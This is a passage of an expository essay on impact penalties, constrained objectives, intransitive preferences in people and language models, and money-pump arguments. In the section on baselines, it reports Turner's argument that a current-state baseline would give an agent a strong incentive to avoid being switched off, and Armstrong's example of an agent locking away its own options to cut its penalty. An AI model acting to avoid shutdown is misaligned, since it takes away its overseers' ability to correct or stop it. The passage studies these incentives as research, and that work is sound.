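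A penalty on impact also has to prevent unwanted effects while allowing wanted ones. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare a robot that could save a little time by walking into a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. They subtract β times the impact from the task reward, and want a β that protects the vase but still allows the omelette. Suppose the omelette is worth 10 and takes three eggs, and each broken object counts as one unit of impact. If the shortcut through the vase is worth 1, any β between 1 and 3.3 works. If the shortcut is worth 5, no β works, because any β high enough to protect the vase also rules out the omelette. Krakovna and her co-authors still prefer a penalty to an absolute ban on irreversible changes, since a ban would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it.

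The units of impact are less familiar than those of energy or money, which makes it harder to guess a sensible price. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s becomes

R(s,a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / scale(s).

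Here ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s,a) is the most the agent can expect to achieve on auxiliary goal i if it starts with action a. The scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s,∅), which makes the penalty roughly independent of the units of the auxiliary goals.

This scaling gives λ one meaningful reference point, at 1. In most of the paper's small test worlds, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. Every Qᵢ(s,a) is then zero, the penalty equals the scale, and the net reward is 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never reaches the goal. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can lower λ until the agent does something useful. This is safe only if the first useful behaviour to appear is also harmless, but in the example with the two jobs, the large job appears first.

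Because the scale depends on the state, the same raw change is penalized more heavily in some states than in others. This breaks no axiom, since each possible course of events still has a single total. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) argue that the original method offers no principled way to choose the penalty's weight, λ, and they adjust it in response to observed losses. Like the robot that switches between sets of weights, an agent whose λ changes can satisfy the axioms at each moment without fitting any single ranking over the whole period.

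### A limit on average cost

A designer who can't decide how heavily to penalise resource use or impact may find it easier to set a limit. In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent moves between states by taking actions, and it maximises its expected reward on the task while keeping the expected total of some other quantity within a limit.

Suppose the limit on expected cost is 5. The robot prefers any lottery within the limit to any lottery above it, and among lotteries within the limit it prefers the one with the higher expected task value. The limit alone doesn't rank the lotteries above it against each other. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* counts something as an objective only if it ranks all policies completely and transitively, so the designer has to add a rule for those lotteries, such as preferring the lower expected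 cost. Completeness and Transitivity then hold.

Independence fails. The table mixes each job half and half with doing nothing:

| Lottery | Average task value | Average cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small job | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Large job | 10 | 6 | No |
| Small job or nothing | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Large job or nothing | 5 | 3 | Yes |

The robot prefers the small job to the large one because only the small job is within the limit. When each job is mixed with the same chance of doing nothing, both lotteries are within the limit, and the robot prefers the one with the large job. This violates independence, which requires the order to stay the same.

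Continuity also fails with the same three plans. The robot ranks the small job first, doing nothing second and the large job last, so continuity requires some mixture of the two jobs to be exactly as good as doing nothing. If the robot does the large job with probability p and the small job otherwise, the average task value is 4 + 6p and the average cost is 4 + 2p. Up to p = 1/2, the mixture is within the limit and has a task value of at least 4, so it is better than doing nothing. Above 1/2, it exceeds the limit and is worse than doing nothing, so no mixture is exactly as good. Oddly, mixing some of the worst plan into the best one improves it until p = 1/2, where the task value reaches 7. Any further increase in p puts the mixture below every lottery within the limit.

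*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses a case of the same kind. The hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two actions, which lead to four possible histories, and must keep the average of a second reward from falling below zero. The agent prefers a lottery over histories that meets this condition to one that doesn't, but its preference reverses when each is mixed equally with a third lottery, which violates Independence. The paper describes a similar failure of Continuity. It also credits Csaba Szepesvári with showing in 2020 that problems with such limits generally can't be turned into ordinary ones by combining the rewards into a single number.

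Bowling and colleagues' main theorem is that, given their way of comparing policies, the hypothesis holds exactly when preferences over histories satisfy the four axioms and a fifth. The fifth requires that putting the same event before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed discount factor for that event. They conclude that constrained problems don't always fit their notion of goals and purposes. Someone who thinks a limit on average cost is a good goal could instead treat the same example as a counterexample to the hypothesis. The theorem is compatible with both readings, and Bowling and colleagues present it as a statement of what the hypothesis requires, without affirming or refuting the hypothesis.

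A limit on average energy use can help keep many robots within a shared budget, but it offers little protection against a bad outcome with a single robot. If a thousand robots share a budget of 5000 units, and chance affects each of them separately, their total use will be close to a thousand times the average, so limiting the average to 5 units does roughly what the budget requires. A single robot with a 1% chance of using 500 units, and otherwise using none, also averages exactly 5 units and is within the limit.

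### How a limit changes the robot's plans

If the robot can randomise, its best plan under the limit is to do the large job with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. This plan has an average cost of 5 and an average task value of 8.33, which is higher than any plan without randomising could achieve under the limit. At a fixed price of 5/3, the large job and doing nothing both score zero, so this mixture ties for best with doing nothing. As with the agent that maximises the smaller of its two average scores, the matching price also depends on the available options. If the large job were worth 12 instead of 10, the price would have to be 2.

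Shakerinava and colleagues trace two awkward features of constrained problems to the loss of both Independence and Continuity. The best policy may have to randomise, and the best stationary policy may depend on where the agent starts. To illustrate the second, suppose the robot is in a corridor and has an even chance of finding the workshop locked. If the workshop is open, the robot can do either job; otherwise it does nothing. From the corridor, a plan to do the large job has an average cost of 3, which is within the limit. For a robot that starts inside the workshop, the same job has a cost of 6, which exceeds it. So the robot that starts in the corridor gives up its plan if it applies the limit again after the door opens.

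The robot could keep to its plan by carrying an allowance forward. The workshop is open half the time and the robot uses nothing when it is locked, so a limit of 5 in the corridor becomes a limit of 10 in the workshop. But the robot then has to remember how likely the door was to be locked, even though it is now open.

### Limits on each outcome

The designer can keep all four axioms by using ESR, which here means applying the limit to each outcome before averaging. For example, an outcome could score its task value if its cost is at most 5, and −100 otherwise. The small job then scores 4 and the large job −100. If each job is replaced by a 50% chance of doing it and a 50% chance of doing nothing, the scores become 2 and −50, so the order stays the same.

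This replaces the limit with a fixed penalty for exceeding it. The robot would accept a 1% chance of a breach for a 99% chance of a task value of 10, since the average is 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, more than the small job offers. A higher penalty makes the robot accept only smaller risks, but no finite penalty rules out every risk. To rule out every such trade, a designer has to give up Continuity and use lexical priority.

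Capping the probability of exceeding the limit instead would bring back the earlier problem, because this is also a limit on average cost. The probability is the average of a cost that equals 1 when the limit is exceeded and 0 otherwise.

Some cautious agents are penalised for variance, which measures how widely their results spread around the average. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. With a high enough penalty, it chooses the opposite of what it received, so its total is always 1. Suppose its score is its total's mean minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 0, for a score of 1.

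Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to their fifth axiom and suggest including the reward already received in the state. An ordinary reward function could then produce the same behaviour in this example, but the variance penalty also violates Independence. The agent prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1, but mixing each half and half with a certain 1 gives scores of 0.75 and 1, which reverses the preference. The other three axioms hold, as they do for the SER agent with the smaller-score rule.

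### Penalties measured from the current state

An impact penalty needs a baseline state to compare an action's result with. Suppose a robot gains 3 for each step it takes along a line, and the penalty is twice the square of the distance from its current position. The robot accepts a move of one step, which has a net value of 3 − 2 = 1, and then accepts another for the same reason. But it refuses to move both steps at once, because it would gain 6 and lose 2 · 2² = 8, for a net value of −2.

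This looks like a cycle: 1 is better than 0, 2 is better than 1, and 0 is better than 2. To see why it isn't one, we can list the net value of every move, assuming that the robot gives back its gains when it retreats:

| Current position | Move to 0 | Move to 1 | Move to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −14 | −5 | 0 |

Each row is a complete and transitive ranking. If the robot averages these values over lotteries, each row satisfies all four axioms. At position 0, the robot ranks 1 first, then 0, then 2. At position 1, it ranks 2 first, then 1, then 0. The apparent cycle combines two comparisons from the first row with one from the second. In the first row, position 1 ranks above position 2, so that row contains no cycle.

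The robot's behaviour doesn't cycle either. Once it is at 2, it would lose 14 by returning to 0, so it stays or moves further on. The tolerance rule also accepts two small trades and rejects the double one, but its comparisons don't depend on where the agent is, so they form a true cycle.

The dependence on the starting point can still defeat the purpose of the penalty. If the robot covers a distance of 2 in n equal steps, the total penalty is 2n(2/n)² = 8/n. The penalty is 8 for one step, 4 for two steps, and 1 for eight steps. Given enough time, the robot can make an arbitrarily large change in small steps for almost no penalty.

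A robot that foresees this and adds up the penalties along whole routes satisfies all four axioms if we treat routes as the outcomes. It can consistently value two single steps at 2 and one double step at −2 because they are different routes. But the designer probably cares more about where the robot ends up than how many steps it took.

With a fixed baseline, the values no longer depend on where the robot is now. If it always measures distance from position 0, the three positions are worth 0, 1 and −2. From position 1, another step lowers the value by 3, so the robot stops there. Each position has a single value, and ranking gambles by their average value satisfies all four axioms.

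The designer could instead keep the moving baseline and make the penalty proportional to distance. With a penalty of 2 per step, two single steps and one double step both bring a net value of 2, so splitting the move has no effect. Attainable utility preservation is similar, since it adds up absolute changes without squaring them. Ignoring scaling and any discounting, raising an auxiliary value from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9 incurs the same penalty as raising it by 0.4 at once. But the proportional penalty still lets the robot make a large total change if each part brings enough reward.

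### Which baseline to use

Real environments also change by themselves, which makes it harder to choose a fixed baseline. The obvious choice is the starting state, which Krakovna and colleagues test in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that compares everything with the starting state takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

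The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is not penalised for it. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as impact. If the rescue earns 1 and the penalty is 0.2 for every step that the vase stays intact, leaving it safe for ten steps gives 1 − 2 = −1. The agent does better by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

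To prevent offsetting, they use a version of the stepwise inaction baseline from attainable utility preservation, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and has no reason to undo the rescue. If the world changes only when the agent acts, doing nothing leaves the current state unchanged, so this baseline is the same as measuring from the current state.

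Krakovna and colleagues combine it with relative reachability, which measures impact by the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. Relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility preservation counts changes in either direction. Both need an extra step to catch delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing since dropping it. The agent therefore has to predict what would happen after its action and after inaction, and compare the two.

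*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika 2020), a forum post by Krakovna, shows that this correction isn't enough. Suppose a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, but if it then does nothing, it runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. Hitting the pedestrian carries a penalty of 10 and braking a penalty of 1. With the stepwise baseline, the car receives the penalty of 10 when it accelerates, because the prediction already includes the collision. After that, driving on is the default and carries no penalty, while braking carries a penalty of 1, so the car has a small incentive not to brake. Similarly, a robot that opens the front door to go shopping has no reason to close it, because the open door has become part of the baseline.

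Vika therefore argues for returning to the baseline of inaction from the start. If the comparison is with a car that never set off, hitting the pedestrian counts as a large change, which the agent can still prevent by braking. To stop the agent from undoing its own task, the designer can reward every state in which the task is complete. In the vase example, the agent would then receive 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for each step that the vase stays intact, so it would have no reason to put the vase back. This requires a task reward that covers everything the agent is supposed to achieve. If that isn't feasible and rewards are rare, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward.

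In the discussion below the post, Turner considers comparing each result with the current state, even when the world is changing. He likes the idea but thinks it would give agents a strong incentive to avoid being switched off. An agent that is running and could keep running would count its own shutdown as a large change. Under the stepwise baseline, accepting shutdown carries no penalty if doing nothing also leads to shutdown.

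Stuart Armstrong also objects there that the stepwise baseline is time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent would give up reward to restrict its own later choices. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to press a red button, and the robot's route takes it towards the button and then away, so that the attainable value goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.3. The penalties total 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If the robot first locks itself permanently out of reach of the button, it incurs a single penalty of 0.5 and can then walk anywhere without further penalty. It never intended to press the button, so the lock changes only its penalty. If the description of the state includes the lock, the robot's plans and later choices agree and it violates none of the axioms, but it still gains by locking itself out.

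## How often people and language models choose in cycles

A designer can work out from a robot's rule for combining objectives whether its preferences contain a cycle. With people and language models, an experimenter sees only the choices, and someone offered the same two options several times often doesn't choose consistently. A single cycle may therefore be a slip. Most of the disagreement about these experiments is over how to tell slips from cyclic preferences.

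### Tversky's five gambles

Tversky handled slips by defining preference as a majority: a person prefers x to y if they choose x more than half the time. Let P(x,y) be the probability that the person chooses x when offered x and y. Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that, for all x, y and z,

if P(x,y) ≥ 1/2 and P(y,z) ≥ 1/2, then P(x,z) ≥ 1/2.

Someone who has a transitive ranking but sometimes chooses against it by mistake still satisfies this condition if they pick the option they prefer in each pair more than half the time.

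Tversky then designed five gambles to identify people who use the tolerance rule, which ignores small differences on the main objective. Each gamble pays a prize with some probability and nothing otherwise.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

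The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made a difference of 1/24 hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the higher prize when two gambles were neighbours in the table and the better chance when they were far apart. Anyone who did this would have a cycle somewhere among the gambles a to e.

In a preliminary test, eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times from each neighbouring pair and three times between a and e. Tversky kept the eight who usually took the higher prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but usually took e over a. This criterion is loose, because a student who ranks e first, followed by a, b, c and d, meets it without any cycle. A student who tossed a coin for every choice would meet it about 16% of the time, so about three of eighteen students would qualify by guessing.

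The eight students came back once a week for five weeks and chose from each of the ten possible pairs 20 times in all, with unrelated gambles in between to make the repetitions harder to remember. They couldn't declare a tie, and after each session they played one of their chosen gambles for money. The first student took a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but took a over e in only 15%.

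The choice proportions of six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity. All the violations were in the predicted direction, which would be unlikely if they were random. Tversky's statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity at the .05 level for five of the eight, and it rejected the tolerance rule for only one.

In an interview afterwards, one student said he chose by the prize when the gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain their own preferences were transitive.

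How often people chose in cycles depended heavily on how much the gambles differed in prize and chance of winning. Tversky gave the preliminary test to 36 other Harvard undergraduates with three sets of gambles. With the original set, 13 of them met the criterion. Only 6 did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and 8 when he cut the steps in the prize to ten cents. About 5 or 6 would meet it by choosing at random, so only the original set produced clearly more cycles than chance.

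A second experiment used college applicants instead of gambles. Thirty-six undergraduates decided which of two applicants to admit, based on percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told them that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Applicants with higher ability ranked lower on the other two traits. Fifteen students mostly ignored small differences in ability but usually chose the applicant with more ability when the difference was large. For each of these students, Tversky estimated how large a difference the student would ignore and built a new set of five applicants around that estimate.

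These fifteen students then chose three times from each pair. Cycles appeared in 30.7% of the triples of applicants. The expected rate was 19.9% if the students satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and 30.2% if they followed the tolerance rule. The comparison matters more than the raw rate, because choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples. In the interviews, a few students emphatically denied that their choices could be intransitive and asked to see the record. One of them, when shown his own cycles, first said he must have made a mistake, but later called the tolerance rule "a reasonable way to make choices".

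### Transitive preferences that change

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute both Tversky's statistics and his definition of preference. Iverson and Falmagne had already raised the statistical objection in 1985, when they showed that Tversky had used the wrong reference distribution. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, and when a student's data violate them, the best-fitting probabilities lie on the edge of the permitted region, where the usual chi-squared distribution doesn't apply. With the right distribution, Iverson and Falmagne found a significant violation for only one student. Regenwetter and his co-authors found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over twenty years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction.

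Their objection to the definition is more fundamental, because it would apply even if the statistics were perfect. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week, always at whichever place on offer is closest to where she has just taught. From nearest to farthest, the order on Mondays is alumni centre, library, coffee shop. On Wednesdays it is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over many weeks she picks the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, although her preferences are transitive every day.

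The workshop robot would do the same if it switched at random between three sets of weights that ranked its plans A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It would choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and would choose B over C and C over A equally often. An observer who used Tversky's definition would mistake its changing weights for cyclic preferences.

Varying preferences can't produce every pattern, however. Suppose someone chooses x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time. Both preferences must then hold together at least 80% of the time, and if the person's preferences are always transitive, they must prefer x to z on all those occasions. In general,

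P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

This condition is called the triangle inequality. Someone who chose x over z only 70% of the time in the example would violate it, even though they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. For up to five options and choices without ties, any choice probabilities that satisfy the triangle inequalities could come from a mixture of transitive rankings.

Tversky's first student violated six of these inequalities. For example, he chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and a over e 15%, and 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 is 1.15, which is more than 1. But he made only 20 choices per pair, so violations of this size can arise by chance, and the test gave a p-value of .34. Six of the eight students violated at least one inequality, but Regenwetter and colleagues found a clearly significant violation for only one student and a borderline one (p = .05) for another.

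They also repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without selecting those who seemed prone to cycles. Each student chose 20 times between the two gambles in every pair from three sets: Tversky's set at 2007 prices, a set with equal average payoffs, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. One student significantly violated the triangle inequalities in both cash sets, and no one else did in any set. Testing each student on each set gave 2 significant results out of 54, and two or three would be expected by chance at the .05 level. In 23 of the 54 cases, the choices satisfied every inequality exactly.

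Satisfying the inequalities doesn't show that a person's preferences are transitive. Suppose someone always prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, but mistakenly chooses the other option a third of the time. Their choice probabilities are the same as the professor's, so the test can't distinguish the two. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that break the inequalities, and the test rejected transitivity in 76.6% of them. The simulation didn't cover people whose cyclic preferences are so noisy that they satisfy the inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also account for the data.

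It also gives a good reason not to measure intransitivity by counting cycles. Suppose someone prefers larger numbers to smaller ones among the whole numbers from 0 to 101. Reversing only the preference between 0 and 2 creates one cyclic triple, while reversing only the preference between 0 and 101 creates a hundred. In the Illinois data, the student with the significant violations had 29 cyclic triples in one cash set and 46 in the other, but twelve data sets with no significant violation had more than 29.

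### Estimating slips from repeated choices

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, used a different model of inconsistency. They assumed that each person has one true preference for each pair, and that these preferences can form a cycle. With some probability e, the person makes an error and reports the wrong preference. If the person faces the same pair twice, the answers differ when exactly one is an error, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If 32% of people reverse their choice, for example, e is 0.2. The method estimates e from these reversals alone, rather than assuming a value that would explain the cycles as errors.

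The researchers applied this to hundreds of people who chose twice from every pair of Tversky's gambles, with the chances of winning written as numbers. Their main analysis covered gambles a, c and e. In the first sample, of 417 students, five people repeated the cycle that Tversky predicted and five repeated the opposite one. Using the model, the researchers estimated that about 5% of the students had truly cyclic preferences. In a second sample of 327 students, with prizes a hundred times as large, the estimate was 1%. The model didn't fit either sample perfectly, partly because some people make more errors than others. When the researchers allowed for this in the first sample, the estimate fell to 3%.

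Most people preferred the gamble with the better chance of winning, even when choosing between neighbouring gambles. This is strong evidence that the tolerance rule does not describe how most people choose between such gambles.

How the gambles were displayed made some difference. Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested another 321 students and 340 people recruited online, and showed everyone the chances as pie charts. The estimated rates of cyclic choice were 1.8% and 1.1% among those who also saw the numbers, and 5.8% among those who saw only the charts. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suspect an illusion in which two similar slices look equal. If so, a person could evaluate each gamble sensibly and still choose in a cycle, because the chance they perceive for one gamble depends on which other gamble is next to it.

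Tversky's looser criterion gives higher rates in the same data. About 8% of the first sample and 9% of the second met it. Among people who saw only pie charts, 17% of the students and 27% of the online recruits met it, compared with 36% of Tversky's own unselected group. So the gap between the two sets of experiments comes partly from the criterion and partly from the display. Focusing on a, c and e could also miss some cycles. Someone who compares neighbouring gambles by prize and all other pairs by chance of winning has a cycle among a, b and c but a transitive order on a, c and e.

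### Models that predict cycles

The triangle inequalities test whether transitive preferences could have produced the data, but not whether a model with cycles would describe them better. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, fitted such a model to Tversky's data and six replications. It is a simple version of the additive-difference model, which compares options objective by objective and adds up the advantages. Let k be the number of steps between two gambles in Tversky's table, from 1 to 4. The strength of preference for the one with the higher prize is

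s = m + nk,

and the probability of choosing it is eˢ/(1 + eˢ), where e is the base of natural logarithms. If s changes sign between k = 1 and k = 4, the person prefers the higher prize at small distances and the better chance at large ones, or the other way round. Either way, the model predicts a violation of weak stochastic transitivity.

For Tversky's first student, the best fit has m = 2.52 and n = −0.98, so s changes sign between two and three steps. The model describes his ten choice proportions well with only two numbers:

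| Steps apart | Predicted share choosing the higher prize | Observed shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 75%, 85%, 80%, 85% |
| 2 | 64% | 70%, 65%, 60% |
| 3 | 40% | 45%, 40% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% |

Ranyard and colleagues found that a model predicting cycles best fitted about a third of participants across the seven data sets. These included 5 of Tversky's original 18 students, 10 of 29 people in a 2014 replication by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, and 14 of 30 in one by Kalenscher and colleagues. They also included 4 of the 18 Illinois students whose data Regenwetter and colleagues had used to argue for transitivity. But in about a third of the cases with predicted cycles, a transitive model also fitted well. Many of the transitive participants seemed to consider only the prize or only the chance of winning, which makes a cycle impossible.

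Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compared the rival explanations using 116 participants from five studies. They added a noisy version of the tolerance rule, in which the strength of preference jumps at a threshold instead of changing gradually. For some participants, the researchers could predict a violation in advance from a separate set of choices. For two-thirds of these participants, either the threshold model or the gradual model fitted best and predicted cycles. For about 20% of all participants, the gradual model predicted violations of transitivity and fitted significantly better than the threshold model.

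This comparison uses Bayes factors, which state how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another. Here are the results for the six of Tversky's students whose choices formed cycles, measured against a model that lets all ten choice probabilities take any value:

| Student | Gradual additive-difference model | Noisy tolerance rule | Varying but transitive preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
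| 1 | 1,398 | 9.9 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 48 | 0.35 | under 0.01 |
| 4 | 196 | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 23 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.50 | under 0.01 |

A model in which preferences vary but are always transitive fits the choices of students 1, 3 and 6 poorly. The p-value of .34 for student 1 meant only that the data didn't rule this model out. An improved version of the test that Iverson and Falmagne corrected also rejects weak stochastic transitivity for all three students, not just one. Student 4 described following the tolerance rule, but his choices fit the gradual model far better. People may be wrong about how they compare options, even when they can describe a rule that roughly matches what they do.

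For students 2, 4 and 5, the evidence for cycles is weaker than the table suggests. The hypothesis of varying preferences allows any mixture of 120 rankings, so its predictions are vague. Bayes factors penalise that vagueness and strongly favour the gradual model when its precise predictions are right. A precise theory of how transitive preferences vary might do equally well for these students, because their choices satisfy the triangle inequalities or nearly do.

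Despite the dispute, it still holds that some people reliably choose in cycles when the options are designed to produce them, but how many people do so is unsettled. Estimates range from about 1% of people shown the chances as numbers to about a third of those who make many repeated choices. Ranyard and colleagues report that earlier Bayesian analyses of four replications found strong evidence, for about a quarter of participants, against the view that their preferences vary but stay transitive. None of these figures measures how common cycles are in everyday decisions. Tversky wrote that he wanted to know whether reliable cycles could be produced and under what conditions, not whether human preferences are transitive in general.

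### Language models

An experimenter can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times, but the order of the options can affect its answers. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If the questions are "x or y", "y or z" and "z or x", it picks x over y, y over z and z over x, which looks like a cycle. If the experimenter asks each question in both orders, the model picks each option in a pair equally often, and the apparent cycle disappears.

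Random errors can also produce cycles. Suppose a model has a transitive ranking of three options and, for each pair, independently gives the answer that matches the ranking with probability q. If it answers once per pair, its answers form a cycle with probability q(1 − q), which is 9% for a model that matches its ranking 90% of the time and 25% for one that guesses. A cycle is stable if it remains when the experimenter presents each pair in both orders and repeats each question often enough for random errors to average out.

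Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked a range of language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, each described in a sentence or so. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. The share of triples that formed a cycle fell as the models became larger and more capable, and it was below 1% for the largest. The largest models can therefore have few stable cycles among outcomes picked at random. This doesn't show how the models would choose among options like Tversky's, where each step trades a small loss on one objective for a small gain on another. People, too, rarely choose in cycles when the options differ widely in value.

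Cycles are easier to find when language models grade other models' answers. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares each model's answers with those of a single baseline model. They found that the judges' preferences were not transitive, so the ranking depended on which model was the baseline. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a single score to each raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. This suggests that the cycles distorted the overall ranking only slightly, although individual verdicts could still be unreliable.

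Win rates over many instructions can form a cycle even if the judge is consistent about each instruction, for the same reason that the professor's choices formed one. One model may write the best code, another the best poems and a third the best summaries. To find out whether the judge's own preferences are cyclic, an experimenter has to test it on three answers to the same instruction.

*BioBlue* (2025), a benchmark by Roland Pihlakas and others, tests how language models handle several objectives over many steps. In some tasks, each quantity has a target level, and too much of it is as bad as too little. The models often did well at first but later began increasing one quantity without limit and neglecting the others. Counting cycles would not reveal this failure, because an agent that maximises a single quantity has transitive preferences.

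## Can an agent with cyclic or incomplete preferences be exploited?

The main argument that cyclic preferences harm an agent is that they expose it to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with something it regards as worse than what it started with.

The workshop robot that counts objectives prefers plan A = (3,2,1) to B = (2,1,3), B to C = (1,3,2), and C to A. Suppose it holds A, and a trader lets it swap plans for a fee of 0.1 points of resource saving per trade:

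| Trade | Robot gives up | Robot gets, after fees | New plan is ahead on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (3, 2, 1) | C (1, 2.9, 2) | Resource saving, low impact |
| 2 | C (1, 2.9, 2) | B (2, 0.8, 3) | Task value, low impact |
| 3 | B (2, 0.8, 3) | A (3, 1.7, 1) | Task value, resource saving |

The robot has its original plan back with 0.3 points less resource saving, and it will accept the same three trades again, losing 3 points over ten rounds. The trader could also demand far more for the second trade. B is already behind C on resource saving, and the size of the gap doesn't matter under the counting rule, so the robot would give up a thousand points for that swap.

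The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a human example. A professor has three possible contracts, and the more prestigious ones pay less. He prefers the more prestigious of two contracts when their salaries are close, and the better-paid one when their salaries are far apart. He pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps and ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

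### A pump that works despite foresight

The robot and the professor consider one trade at a time. Gustafsson argues that a money pump counts against someone's rationality only if they know in advance which offers are coming, since anyone can lose money to a person who knows more. But an agent with this knowledge can work backwards from the last offer, a method called backward induction. Suppose the robot knows that the trader will offer the three trades in the table and then leave:

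1. At the third trade, it would swap B for A.
2. So accepting the second trade means ending up with A after three fees, while refusing it means keeping C after one fee. The robot prefers C, so it would refuse.
3. So accepting the first trade means ending up with C after one fee. The robot prefers this to A, so it accepts.

It pays one fee for a plan it prefers to the original, and the pump fails.

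Gustafsson's "Upfront Money Pump" changes the order of the offers. The robot holds A, and the trader makes up to three offers, leaving as soon as the robot accepts one. The first is to keep A with a deduction of 0.1 points of resource saving. The second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C, both with no deduction.

1. At the third offer, the robot would take C, because it prefers C to A.
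2. At the second offer, it therefore has a choice between B and C, and it would take B.
3. At the first offer, it has a choice between B and A with the fee, (3, 1.9, 1). It prefers the latter, so it pays.

The robot could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. It foresees everything correctly, and it pays because it knows what it would do later. If the trader asks for extra impact instead of resources, the fee has no upper limit. A is already behind B on low impact, so the robot would rather have A with a low-impact score of −1000 than have B. Gustafsson shows that a long enough series of offers makes even an agent that considers the size of a loss pay over a million dollars for A, provided that a difference of a penny doesn't change its preferences.

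He also considers a version in which the trader repeats rejected offers, but he sees a weakness in its assumption that the agent trusts itself to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. It is not obvious why the agent should. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't need this assumption, because each choice that backward induction recommends ends the series.

### Sticking to a plan

The robot could avoid the loss by deciding at the start to refuse all three offers and sticking to that decision. This is called resolute choice, which *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) traces to McClennen (1990). An agent that carries out its plans can depart from expected-utility theory without ever following a strategy that is worse than another available strategy whatever happens. According to the paper, the fundamental problem is whether such resolve is psychologically feasible.

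A cyclic agent first needs a way to choose a plan. If it refuses every trade, it keeps A, but it prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, so no plan is best. Gustafsson describes a rule that would permit A, B or C but exclude A with the fee, because A is better than A with the fee and better than everything that A with the fee is better than. An agent using this rule could plan to keep A, but when the trader offered C, it would have to refuse a plan it prefers.

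Gustafsson goes through several accounts of how an agent could do this and rejects them all:

- It might act against its preference. But its preferences are supposed to include everything it cares about, so Gustafsson considers this irrational.
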